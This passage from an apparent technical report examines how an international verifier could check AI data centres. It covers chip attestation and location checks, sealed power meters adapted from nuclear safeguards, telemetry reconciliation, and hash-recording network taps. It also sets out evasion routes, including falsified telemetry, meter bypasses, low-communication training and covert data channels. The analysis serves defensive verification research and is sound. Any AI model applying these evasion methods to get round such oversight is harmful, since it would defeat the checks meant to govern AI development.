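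The service also checks each accelerator's integrity daily or on demand. The accelerator signs measurements of its configuration, and a separate Nvidia service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, although H100s can still send telemetry. Nvidia describes signatures for the configuration measurements but not for the power or utilization readings, so a pass would not prove that those readings are genuine.

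The operator also decides much of what the service records. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer installs the agent on each server and assigns the server to a location group. A verifier can therefore treat the group's name only as the operator's declaration.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export control program. The company will require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The system covers more than 100,000 accelerators and estimates their location partly from communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

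Location checks of this kind rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km from that server, and using several servers can narrow down the area. Assuming typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light gives a smaller area, but a chip on an unusually fast private line might then seem closer than it is. The check also fails if someone copies the chip's private key to a chip elsewhere. When it works, it can usually show which region a chip is in, but not which hall.

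*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by the Georgetown University research center CSET, favors such timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. An international verifier would have the same reason not to depend on a chip maker's service.

### Legal requirements

Nvidia's rule for neoclouds is a company policy, but the Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would create a legal requirement for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the government would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site would qualify, so the bill does not necessarily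 require telemetry.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill had not become law by December 4, 2026, though congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The bill concerns where chips are, not what they compute. Neither it nor the European Union's annual energy reports would give a verifier power or utilization readings from individual accelerators.

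## Independently installed sealed meters compared with operator telemetry

Operator telemetry passes through software the operator controls. The verifier supplies or authenticates a sealed meter, and tampering with it leaves evidence. The IAEA has kept sealed instruments running in nuclear plants for decades. A few sealed meters could record how much electricity a data center uses, but not what each accelerator does with it, so a verifier would also want telemetry and could check the two against each other.

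### Instruments that run without an inspector

The IAEA's 2011 equipment guide describes the usual unattended monitoring system as a set of sensors connected to a tamper-indicating cabinet, which holds a computer, a unit that collects the sensors' signals and a battery for short power cuts. Before installation, technicians run the whole system on simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it will run between inspectors' visits, so that faulty parts fail where they are easy to replace.

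An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* reports about 160 such systems, with 700 detectors and sensors, in more than 40 countries. In a 2025 report, the IAEA said its unattended systems, cameras and electronic seals had an availability above 99.9 percent.

A seal shows whether someone has opened an enclosure, but it doesn't prevent them from opening it. The simplest kind is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The cap's inner surface has random scratches and solder marks, which inspectors compare with a picture taken before installation. Electronic seals use a loop of optical fiber. The seal sends a light pulse through the loop about every 125 milliseconds and records the time of any opening. If someone drills into its housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to sign and encrypt data. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years keeps this protection working.

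Inspectors have to examine the cabinet and the wire as well as the seal, because an intruder could cut through the back of the cabinet and leave the seal intact. The IAEA's glossary therefore treats all three as one sealing system.

Sensor signals are vulnerable to tampering until the instrument signs them. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a plant where long cables carried raw sensor signals to the electronics that digitized them. The cables had not been enclosed in tamper-indicating conduit during construction, so workers had to add several hundred meters of it afterward, along with sealed junction boxes. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work. Signed data can travel through ordinary cables, and in at least one installation they cross the host country's network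 and are stored on its computers.

Before the IAEA approves an instrument, experts look for ways to defeat it. They assume the attacker is the plant's operator, backed by its government, which is also the right assumption for an international agreement on AI.

Many systems also send their data to IAEA offices, along with reports on the equipment's condition. The IAEA collects these reports every night, so technicians can often spot a failing part before any measurements are lost.

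### An enrichment monitor and a shared scale

The online enrichment monitor shows how much of a measuring system needs protection. Like the continuous enrichment monitor, it counts gamma rays from uranium-235 in a plant's pipes. According to the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories developed it, the count depends on both the enrichment and the amount of gas in the pipe, so the monitor also measures the gas's pressure and temperature to estimate its density:

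enrichment = calibration constant × gamma-ray count rate ÷ gas density

If someone made the pressure gauge read 10 percent high, uranium enriched to 5.5 percent would appear to be enriched to 5.0 percent, even if the gamma-ray detector worked perfectly. The gauge therefore needs as much protection as the detector. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) reports that the IAEA built a field version of the monitor with the agency's standard physical and data security and began to install it.

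An inspectorate can also share an instrument with the operator. The IAEA checks and seals such joint-use equipment. According to Tolk and colleagues, the operator may then open it only with an inspector present, and IAEA staff maintain every part that matters for security. The operator may also have to wait for some of the data, because an operator who knew the reading could copy it into the declaration. Since 2009, the IAEA has had an automated system that releases data to national authorities only after it has received and checked the declaration.

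A less intrusive option is to copy the signal from the operator's own instrument. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a device that connects to the cable between an instrument and the operator's computer. The device signs and encrypts a copy of all data passing through the cable and sends the copy to the inspectors. The operator's signal has to continue unchanged even if the device loses power, and inspectors must not be able to send anything back through the device.

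The prototypes passed their laboratory tests, but the researchers identified a small theoretical risk of copying errors. Unlike a normal receiver, the device can't request retransmission of a damaged message, because doing so would interfere with the operator's line.

For a trial at the Springfields fuel plant in England, the team planned to copy data from a barcode scanner and a scale that weighs uranium cylinders. The connection to the scale came after its control terminal, so the inspectors would receive only the weights that the terminal sent. Even an exact copy would be wrong if the scale was wrong. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, reports on the completed trial and presents EDAS as a possible complement to the inspectors' own instruments.

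A data center verifier could copy readings from the operator's existing electricity meters in the same way. This would be cheap and would prevent later changes to the record, but the verifier would still have to establish that the meters were accurate.

### From selection to repair

No trial of a sealed electricity meter at an AI data center appears to have been published, but nuclear safeguards practice suggests how one could work.

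The operator and the verifier would first agree on a meter model and its location. The operator will want to take the meter apart to check for a hidden microphone or radio, while the verifier will worry that the operator could alter it in the process. They could solve this by buying more meters than they need. The operator would choose some at random to dismantle, and the verifier would keep the rest under seal until installation.

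Installing new instrument transformers at the feed requires switching off the line, so the best time is during construction or a planned outage. The verifier could instead connect a meter to the existing transformers, but the wires from the transformers to the meter would need protection. At the reference facility, each current transformer delivers about 3.7 amperes to the meter. If someone diverted 0.19 amperes around the meter on each of the three wires, the reading would fall by 5 percent. This would hide 7 MW, enough to power 5,000 accelerators with their share of servers and cooling.

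Both parties would then calibrate the complete system, from the transformers to the stored reading, against a reference instrument. They would seal the transformer terminals, wiring and meter cabinet, photograph the seals and record the settings. From then on, the meter would sign every reading along with the time and a sequence number, and store the readings locally if the connection failed.

Only the verifier's staff would repair the meter, but electricians may need to open a sealed cabinet in an emergency. The agreement should let them do so, provided the operator notifies the verifier immediately. A second meter on the same line would continue the record while the first was out of service. A meter with 99.9 percent availability would be out of service for almost nine hours a year, but two such meters that failed independently would be out at the same time for only about 30 seconds a year.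 A power cut or a deliberate attack could still disable both.

A gap in the record needs an explanation even if the seals are intact. In three days, the reference facility could execute about 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40 percent utilization, a tenth of the 10<sup>26</sup> run in the earlier examples. The verifier could use downstream meters, the utility's billing records and telemetry to narrow down what happened. If someone may have tampered with the meter, the verifier would have to replace its keys, inspect and recalibrate it, and treat all readings since the last successful inspection as doubtful.

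Secure meters also protect an honest operator. Tolk and colleagues point out that errors or tampering by an unknown third party could otherwise put a legitimate plant under suspicion.

Parts of this system have been through tests on AI hardware:

| Part of the system | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Comparison of telemetry with outside meters | Tests on individual graphics cards and servers, and by Meta on groups of racks |
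| Recognition of training from a current probe | Two studies, each on a single H200 |
| Recognition of training at the feed | Simulations |
| Sealed meter with signed readings | Long used in nuclear plants, proposed for AI |
| Comparison of telemetry for a whole site with a sealed feed meter | Proposed |

Scher and Thiergart expect most technical methods for verifying AI agreements to need years of development, although physical inspections can often take their place. Sealed electricity meters are probably among the easier methods to develop because the meters, seals and signatures already exist. Someone still has to combine them and have experts try to defeat the combined system.

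### Strengths and weaknesses

| | Operator telemetry | Sealed meters on the feed and on-site power sources |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Power, temperature, clock speed and activity of each accelerator | Total electricity, or the output of each source |
| Coverage | Registered accelerators that report | All equipment on the metered lines, registered or not |
| Independence | Depends on the operator's software unless the chip signs the readings | Does not depend on the operator's software |
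| Installation | Mostly present already | Possible outage, protected wiring and regular inspections |
| Typical failures | Missing reports, false values, shared sensor errors | Bypassed line, altered transformer, broken seal |
| Business secrets | Can reveal how individual jobs run | Reveals site activity, and job patterns if readings are frequent |

Telemetry is attractive because operators already collect it for every accelerator at little extra cost. If 1,000 accelerators start behaving differently from the rest, telemetry can identify them, whereas a feed meter can at best show that the total has changed. Telemetry from honest operators would also help a verifier learn what normal work looks like.

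A sealed meter gives far less detail than operator telemetry, but an operator can't change its readings by rewriting a driver. It also measures the power used by accelerators missing from the operator's register, if that power comes through a metered line. This protection becomes expensive closer to the chips because it requires more meters. The reference facility would need about 165 meters for its feed, generators and backup supply outputs, and another 6,250 for its rack inputs. That is almost nine times the IAEA *Bulletin*'s count of detectors and sensors.

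Nuclear inspectors also combine their own measurements with the operator's. *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts For Fuel Reprocessing* (Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues, 1981) calculated the chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg of plutonium within a week. In the part of the plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the chance was 97 percent if inspectors relied only on their own measurements, and 94 percent if they also used unverified figures from the operator and tested for falsification. Both results assume that the inspectors' own data were valid and about as accurate as the operator's. The sealed feed meter would supply such data for a data center's total electricity use.

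### Adding up the telemetry

Engineers already make similar comparisons to understand their own machines. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) compares energy records from the servers of the Sierra supercomputer with readings from meters that each measure the power supplied to a section of 360 servers. The difference was about 15 watts per server for network switches, plus 15 percent for power supply and other losses.

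A verifier would have to measure the loss separately, because the 15 percent estimated in this way would include the consumption of any undeclared equipment running on the same section.

At the reference facility, the accelerators' telemetry should add up to 70 MW at full load. The next table adds the other loads and compares the sum with the sealed feed meter. It assumes that on-site generators are off and the amount of stored energy doesn't change. The figure for other server components comes from tests on a few identical servers, and the cooling equipment has its own sealed meters. All errors are standard errors with assumed values.

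| Term | Power (MW) | Assumed error | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, from telemetry | 70.0 | 2% | 1.40 |
| Other server components, including losses in the racks | 57.0 | 2% | 1.14 |
| Cooling and other building loads | 7.6 | 1% | 0.08 |
| Conversion losses before the racks | 5.4 | 10% | 0.54 |
| Sum | 140.0 | | 1.89 |
| Sealed feed meter | 140.0 | 0.2% | 0.28 |
| Difference | 0.0 | | 1.91 |

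The 2 percent for the accelerators is an error they all share. Each sensor also has an error of its own. If s is the shared error, i is the independent error of one sensor and n is the number of accelerators, the relative error of the sum is:

√(s<sup>2</sup> + i<sup>2</sup>/n)

For a server with eight accelerators, an independent error of 5 percent per sensor still adds an error of 1.8 percent to the total. For the whole site, the independent error is negligible, so only the shared error of 2 percent remains.

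Shared errors occur in practice. Meta's rack power supplies consistently read too high, and Ardestani and colleagues got the best match with sensors on the panels that supply the racks by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings. This correction is sensible for running a site, but a verifier who adjusts telemetry to fit another meter can't count the agreement between them as evidence.

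Two readings can also agree because they have the same source. On an IBM server, two components reported matching values for total power, but *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) notes that both values could have come from the same sensors. The match therefore did not show that either was accurate.

The sum must also include equipment outside the servers. At Meta's site, the network that connects the accelerators uses 8 to 9 percent of the power. If the verifier left out 8 percent of the reference facility's load, the sum would be 11 MW too low, and the gap could be mistaken for 8,000 undeclared accelerators.

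Telemetry also arrives late. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that readings on the Summit supercomputer were time-stamped an average of 2.5 seconds after measurement. If the reference facility's load suddenly rose by 50 MW, such a delay would make the two records disagree by 50 MW for 2.5 seconds. Over an hour, the mismatch would be only about 0.025 percent of the energy, so the verifier should compare hourly totals.

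### A better estimate from 200 meters

The verifier can reduce the largest errors by putting accurate meters on the inputs of 200 randomly chosen servers out of 12,500. For each of these, the verifier subtracts the accelerators' reported power from the metered input. The average difference then provides an estimate for the whole site:

power at the racks = total telemetry + 12,500 × average difference

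If all the telemetry reads 2 percent high, the first term is 1.4 MW too high and the second is 1.4 MW too low, so the shared error cancels out.

If the difference varies by 0.5 kW from server to server, averaging over 200 servers leaves an error of 0.44 MW for the site. A shared error of 0.2 percent in the new meters adds 0.25 MW. With the other terms unchanged, the total error of the comparison falls from 1.91 to 0.80 MW.

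The operator's telemetry is useful even though the verifier doesn't trust it. Servers running different jobs might differ by 2 kW in total power, so readings from 200 meters alone would leave an error of 1.8 MW. Telemetry accounts for most of that variation.

This method would also expose a cheat that the simple sum would miss. Suppose an operator has 2,000 undeclared accelerators on a hidden branch, which use 2.8 MW with their servers and cooling. The operator changes the telemetry so that each of the 100,000 declared accelerators reports 28 watts too much, an increase of only 4 percent. The simple sum then matches the feed meter exactly. The 200 meters would remove the false 2.8 MW from the estimate, so the estimate would again fall short of the feed meter reading.

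An operator who knew which servers had meters could leave the telemetry from those servers unchanged and inflate the readings from the rest. The verifier should therefore move the meters from time to time and check whether the telemetry shows less power for metered servers than for others running the same job.

### When to investigate

With a limit of two standard errors, the verifier would investigate a difference of at least 3.8 MW using the simple sum, or 1.6 MW using the 200 meters. These differences equal the power used by about 2,700 and 1,100 accelerators, including their share of servers and cooling. The 1.6 MW limit is close to the 1.8 MW in the earlier example with 6,250 less accurate rack meters.

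A difference in either direction needs an explanation. If the feed meter shows more than the sum, equipment may be missing from the register, the telemetry may read too low, or losses may be higher than expected. If it shows less, the site may have an unmetered power source, or the telemetry may read too high.

The verifier can learn more by watching how the difference changes with load. A shared telemetry error of 2 percent causes a difference of 1.4 MW at full load but only 0.7 MW when the accelerators use half as much power. A constant undeclared load of 1.4 MW would cause the same difference at both levels. An operator could make the two cases look alike by raising and lowering the undeclared load along with the declared one.

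A sudden change in the difference between metered and reported power is suspicious even below the limit. If the difference stays near 1.2 MW for months and then rises to 2.0 MW with no change in the work or equipment, calibration error is an unlikely cause. The extra 0.8 MW could supply about 570 accelerators. Before starting an inspection, the verifier would check for missing reports, because telemetry that omits 1 percent of the accelerators leaves 0.7 MW unexplained.

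The verifier also can't rely indefinitely on old measurements of the other server components. Kimpson and colleagues warn against subtracting a fixed overhead from a power reading, because the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states. An operator could slow the fans and use the saved electricity for undeclared work, so the 200 meters have to stay in use while the site is running.

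### Why agreement does not prove the workload

If the sealed meters and the operator's telemetry agree hour after hour, the accelerators' total reported power is probably close to correct. The operator could still falsify other signals in the telemetry, for example by labeling a training run as inference.

The total also doesn't confirm the readings of individual accelerators. Suppose one group of accelerators runs training at 700 watts per chip while another group of equal size runs inference at 500 watts. The operator could swap the two sets of readings without changing the sum. Sealed meters on the backup supply outputs would make this harder, because each output supplies about 1,000 accelerators and their readings would have to add up to that output's metered total.

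Even with true power readings for every accelerator, the verifier would still need re-execution or other evidence that the declared work took place.

### What power readings reveal about a business

Frequent readings can help a competitor as well as a verifier. A feed meter that takes several readings a second could show when a large training run starts and ends, how long each step takes and how often the run breaks down. A competitor might use this to guess when a company will release its next model.

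Readings closer to the chips reveal more. For *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put a meter that recorded 120 values a second on the supply to a rack of 36 servers to identify the programs running there. Kimpson and colleagues cite attacks in which even a machine's own power counters revealed a model's design.

Harmless-looking data can also become sensitive when combined. In planning the Springfields trial, Thomas and colleagues noted that a long record of barcodes and weights would let inspectors estimate how much uranium the plant processed and which cylinders were inside. At a data center, hourly energy totals and a register of chips would similarly indicate how busy the company was and how much spare capacity it had.

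| What the verifier receives | What the verifier can check | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly energy total | Rough upper bound on computation | Overall activity |
| Hourly totals | Agreement between telemetry and the feed meter | Daily demand, and the start and end of large jobs |
| Several readings a second | Training rhythm | Step length, interruptions and saved copies |
| Daily result calculated on site | Whether the training detector raised an alarm | Little beyond the result |
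| Millions of readings a second from one accelerator | Kind of calculation | Possibly the model's design |

The verifier can compare the two records using hourly totals, so faster readings can stay inside the site. A sealed computer next to the feed meter could run the training detector and send only a daily "alarm" or "no alarm". The continuous enrichment monitor limits its output in a similar way.

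The operator could also add up the telemetry on site and send the verifier the total each hour, along with a digest of the individual readings. The verifier could later ask for the readings of a few randomly chosen servers and check them against the digest. The operator would not have to hand over all 100,000 power records, but could not change any of them after learning which ones the verifier wanted.

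If the detector raises an alarm, the verifier will want to see the original readings. The sealed computer could encrypt them and keep them for an agreed period, with each party holding one of the two keys needed to open them. The operator might refuse to use its key, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as grounds for an inspection. A short storage period would protect more secrets but prevent the verifier from checking old readings with a better detector.

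## Taps on external and inter-hall network links

Sealed meters can confirm how much power the accelerators used, but the verifier must rely on the operator's account of what they used it for. Network taps can provide more specific evidence. The number of bytes on a link can show whether two halls are working on the same training run, and the content can show a customer's prompts and the model's responses. Because that content is highly confidential, recent proposals try to let a verifier check it without reading it.

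### What each link carries

A verifier could place taps on the outside fiber, on the links between halls or sites, or on the links among servers within a hall. The traffic they would record depends on how the accelerators share the work.

A large training run usually keeps many copies of the model, each on its own group of accelerators, and gives each copy different data. At each step, the copies exchange gradients, which are lists of numbers used to adjust each parameter. Copies that only answer requests have no gradients to exchange.

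| Link | During training | During inference |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fiber | Commands, status reports, new training data, sometimes the finished model | Prompts, answers and new models to serve |
| Links between halls or sites | Gradients if one run spans both, otherwise mainly files from shared storage | Model files, and requests that one hall forwards to another |
| Links among servers | Gradients, intermediate results, training data and saved copies of the model | Model files, and intermediate results if one copy spans several servers |

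Reinforcement learning mixes the two patterns. If one hall generates answers and another adjusts the parameters, the first sends text and the second sends back updated parameters, so the large transfers go mainly from the second hall to the first.

### Two terabytes against four megabytes

At 2 bytes per parameter, a gradient for a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB), and each copy of the model has to contribute this much for every update. If the model updates every 10 seconds, one copy's gradients average 200 gigabytes (GB) per second. That is 50,000 times as much data as a million text tokens per second, which take up only 4 megabytes (MB) per second at about 4 bytes per token.

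*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) makes a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB per update, while a group of 72 accelerators serving the model would produce about 1.4 MB of text per second.

Real customer traffic is larger than the bare text because servers often wrap each token in a message with labels and identifiers. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), assumes 250 bytes per token and calculates that 256 H100-generation accelerators would send about 0.77 gigabits per second. At the same rate, the reference facility would send about 300 gigabits, or 38 GB, per second if it ran only inference.

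Suppose the reference facility has two halls with 50,000 accelerators each and trains the trillion-parameter model in both. Each hall can add up the gradients from its own copies of the model and send only the total, so each update sends 2 TB in each direction over the inter-hall link, however many copies there are. With an update every 10 seconds, this traffic would fill four 400-gigabit links in each direction.

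An operator can cut this traffic to a quarter by compressing each number from 16 bits to 4. Synchronizing less often reduces it more. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of accelerators trains independently for perhaps 100 or 500 steps and then sends the others only the accumulated change in its parameters.

Sharding, which divides the parameters and gradients among accelerators, doesn't by itself reduce the total traffic between halls. If all 50,000 accelerators in a hall split the 2 TB equally, each sends 40 MB, but the link between the halls still carries 2 TB. Some forms of sharding increase the traffic, because accelerators have to fetch missing parameters from one another during every step. An operator would therefore keep all the shards of each copy of the model within one hall.

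| Exchange between the two halls | Average data per step, each way | Average rate at 10 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit numbers | 2 TB | 200 GB per second |
| Every step, 4-bit numbers | 0.5 TB | 50 GB per second |
| Every 500 steps, 16-bit numbers | 4 GB | 0.4 GB per second |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit numbers | 1 GB | 0.1 GB per second |

Even the last rate is 25 times the data rate of a million text tokens per second. But it is less than 1 percent of the 38 GB per second that the facility could send to customers, so measuring the total volume on the outside fiber would not reveal it.

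### A test with four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between two servers with two A100 accelerators each. Ordinary training of language models sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second, and video generation stayed lower because each video took longer to compute.

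They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters using DiLoCo and synchronized the servers every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining exchanges still caused spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above the alarm threshold of 1 MB per second.

A more careful operator could avoid such spikes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, might need even less communication. It synchronizes one part of the model at a time, which spreads the traffic more evenly. The monitor also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts. A second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would catch many of these.

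The test was small, and its monitor was a program on the operator's own servers, a setup the researchers call trivially spoofable. They did not test reinforcement learning or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters, both of which may need much less communication. The threshold would also have to suit the site, because image generation came close to it at only one request every two seconds, and loading a model onto the accelerators exceeded it.

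### Using byte counts to find connected halls

Byte counts are most useful on links where the operator has declared little traffic. If two halls supposedly serve different customers, large transfers in both directions at regular intervals are hard to explain. A model file, by contrast, is normally sent only occasionally and in one direction. O'Gara and colleagues note that knowing which accelerators are connected helps check claims about a training run.

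The verifier needs taps on every link that leaves each hall, because the halls could otherwise exchange gradients through the internet or a third building. The taps would still work if the traffic were encrypted, because encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its approximate size.

An agreement could also limit the links' capacity. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting about 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limiting their outside connection to a rate high enough for text and too low for gradients. If the two halls could exchange only 1 MB per second, sending 0.5 TB of compressed changes would take almost six days. The 500 steps between exchanges take less than an hour and a half, so the limit would slow the run by a factor of about 100. Less frequent exchanges would reduce the delay, but the copies would drift further apart and the model might be worse.

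A run that stays within one hall produces no traffic between halls. At 40 percent utilization, 50,000 accelerators in one hall of the reference facility could execute 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days. Cankaya points out that Google connects more than 9,000 of its accelerators in a single pod, and that an entire training run for a leading model could take place inside one pod without crossing a tap between pods. To rule out such a run, a verifier needs taps inside the hall or some way to check the content of the traffic that leaves it.

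### Recording traffic without reading it

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a check in 2026. The reasoning is that an operator who uses accelerators in secret has to send instructions in and get results out. If the verifier can account for all outgoing data by recalculating it from the incoming data and the declared model, the operator has little room to send out secret results.

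The check relies on hashes, short codes of the same kind as the digests in attestation. Nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash, so once the verifier has a message's hash, the operator can keep the message private but can't later replace it.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this would work for inference. The accelerators sit in closed units of perhaps a few hundred, and each unit can communicate with the outside only through tapped links. Recording then takes place continuously:

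1. A customer's request enters the unit, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap sees both as part of one stream of bytes, along with file transfers and maintenance commands.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each group of data packets. It does not interpret their contents.
3. The tap sends signed hashes through an optical fiber that splits in two, so that the operator and the verifier receive the same signal. Each stores the hashes and notes when they arrived.
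4. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap has sent nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the original data, known as plaintext, and writes a manifest that states what each series of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request.

At any later time, the verifier can check a sample:

1. The verifier selects hashes at random.
2. The operator loads the matching plaintext into a secure environment inside the data center, along with the manifest entries and the details needed for re-execution.
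3. Computers in this environment confirm that the plaintext gives the recorded hashes and matches the manifest.
4. They run the declared model on the recorded request and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. They check whether the work was permitted, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. If the computers agree, they release a brief result to both parties. The plaintext stays inside.

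If the plaintext is missing or has the wrong hash, the operator fails the check. A different result on re-execution is less conclusive, because either a false declaration or a technical fault could cause it. If the computers' results differ from one another, the computers release nothing, and the parties investigate.

The verifier needs only a small sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of all requests would fail, provided the check catches every false one. A larger site does not require a larger sample, but more requests could escape detection there. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 accelerators serve 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 percent of those is 17 million.

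Training is harder to cover than inference. Gradients would cross the boundary of a small unit at very high rates, so the closed unit might have to contain the whole training cluster. Alternatively, additional taps could be placed on the fast links inside the cluster, but they could record only a sample of the traffic.

### Why the parties need not trust each other's chips

Both parties need to trust the tap, because it handles the operator's secrets and the verifier relies on its output. Rival governments would struggle to agree on a chip that both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits that an inspector could find. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple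 devices.

Cankaya's design instead lets each party check the other's devices with its own. The only parts that both must trust are simple ones without digital logic, such as the splitter that divides the light in a fiber. A basic splitter is two glass fibers fused together that inspectors can examine under a microscope.

The operator can see every hash the verifier's tap sends and recalculate it. But a malicious tap might still hide information in the timing or color of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator converts the signal to electricity and back to light, then forwards it with different timing. The operator could also use this step to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

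The secure environment contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They receive the same data and release a result only if they all agree. An attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way to falsify a result, so they should have as few parts and as little software in common as possible.

Re-execution also needs fast accelerators, which are too complex to inspect thoroughly. A small trusted device therefore sends the accelerator only the recorded request, then compares the accelerator's output with the recorded answer. This keeps a compromised accelerator from simply copying the recorded answer.

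A malicious computer could still leak information by deliberately disagreeing with the others, since each such failure could convey one bit to the verifier. Cankaya proposes a limit on the number of failures, beyond which the parties would investigate. Both parties also have to guard the building and inspect the cables, because none of these checks would help if traffic could bypass the tap.

### Taps closer to the accelerators

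Baker and colleagues proposed network taps in 2025 as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Their taps would record random samples of the data exchanged between servers, or even between individual accelerators, including the small programs that the accelerators run. The verifier would rerun some of these programs and try to establish that the cluster ran only the declared code, a step that Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

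| | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|
| Main location of taps | Inside the cluster, at accelerators or servers | At the boundary of a closed unit |
| What the taps record | Random samples of internal data and programs | Hashes of all traffic in and out |
| What the verifier re-executes | Individual programs | Whole requests, or steps of a training run |
| Basis for trusting the devices | Both parties inspect a common design | Each party checks the other's devices with its own |
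| Main weakness | Data rates, and reconstructing the code from samples | Secret work whose results never leave the unit or leave undetected |

Taps inside the cluster could provide direct evidence of secret work even if its results never left the cluster. But a server-level link carries on the order of 100 GB per second, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds. Taps on an accelerator's links to its memory or immediate neighbors would have to handle even higher data rates and would require changes to proprietary hardware. Baker and colleagues expect that taps farther out might mainly supplement re-execution, which is close to the role Cankaya gives them.

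*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a Secure Gateway Device for the boundary. The device would calculate hashes and guard against information hidden in the timing and format of network traffic.

### Secret channels

An operator who can't use a tapped link might try to get results out through radio signals, vibrations or the power supply. Cankaya compares the speed of such channels with the speed an operator would need. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators produces around 100 million tokens per second, and sending out only 0.1 percent of them takes at least 1.6 megabits per second. One of the fastest demonstrated methods, which picks up radio emissions from a computer's memory, reached about 1,000 bits per second at a distance of 3 meters. Shielding and radio jamming could reduce that speed further.

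Sending a secretly trained 2 TB model out of the building at 1,000 bits per second would take about 500 years. But an operator could keep the model inside and send out only its answers. The same channel could carry about 60 tokens per second, enough for an occasional valuable result.

Permitted traffic can also hide information. If each accelerator at the reference facility reported its temperature once a second and the operator could choose the last bit of each reading, the reports could carry 100 kilobits of hidden data per second. Re-execution would not expose this, because nobody can recalculate an old temperature reading. An agreement could require less frequent or less precise reports in a fixed format.

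Packet headers, which tell the network where to deliver data, can also be used for hidden communication. A device called an active warden rewrites the headers and changes the timing of the packets. Cankaya estimates that such measures could limit hidden communication to roughly 100 bits per second, but calls this an informed guess because data on real AI data center traffic was not available.

### Encrypted traffic

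The hash of an encrypted message proves little unless someone can decrypt the message later. In many data centers this would not be a problem. According to Cankaya, providers usually decrypt customer traffic before it reaches the AI data center. If the internal network uses encryption, the operator normally has the keys and can supply them to the secure environment after a session ends. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya also suggests depositing the keys in escrow.

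Confidential computing is an exception, because it withholds the keys from the data center's operator. An agreement could prohibit it on tapped links, but customers would lose some protection against the operator. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing keys only to chips that the operator supervises, if the hardware allows it. Nvidia is extending confidential computing to more of its connections, so the problem may grow.

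### Getting exactly the same answer

Two runs of the same request can give slightly different results even when the operator is honest, because computers round numbers after each calculation. For example, a computer that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds down each time. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first and then adds the sum to 1,000, it gets 1,001. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order when they process more requests at once or when the operator divides the model among them differently.

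A small difference can change a token and therefore the hash. If the verifier tolerates such differences, an operator could use them to hide information in the choice of tokens.

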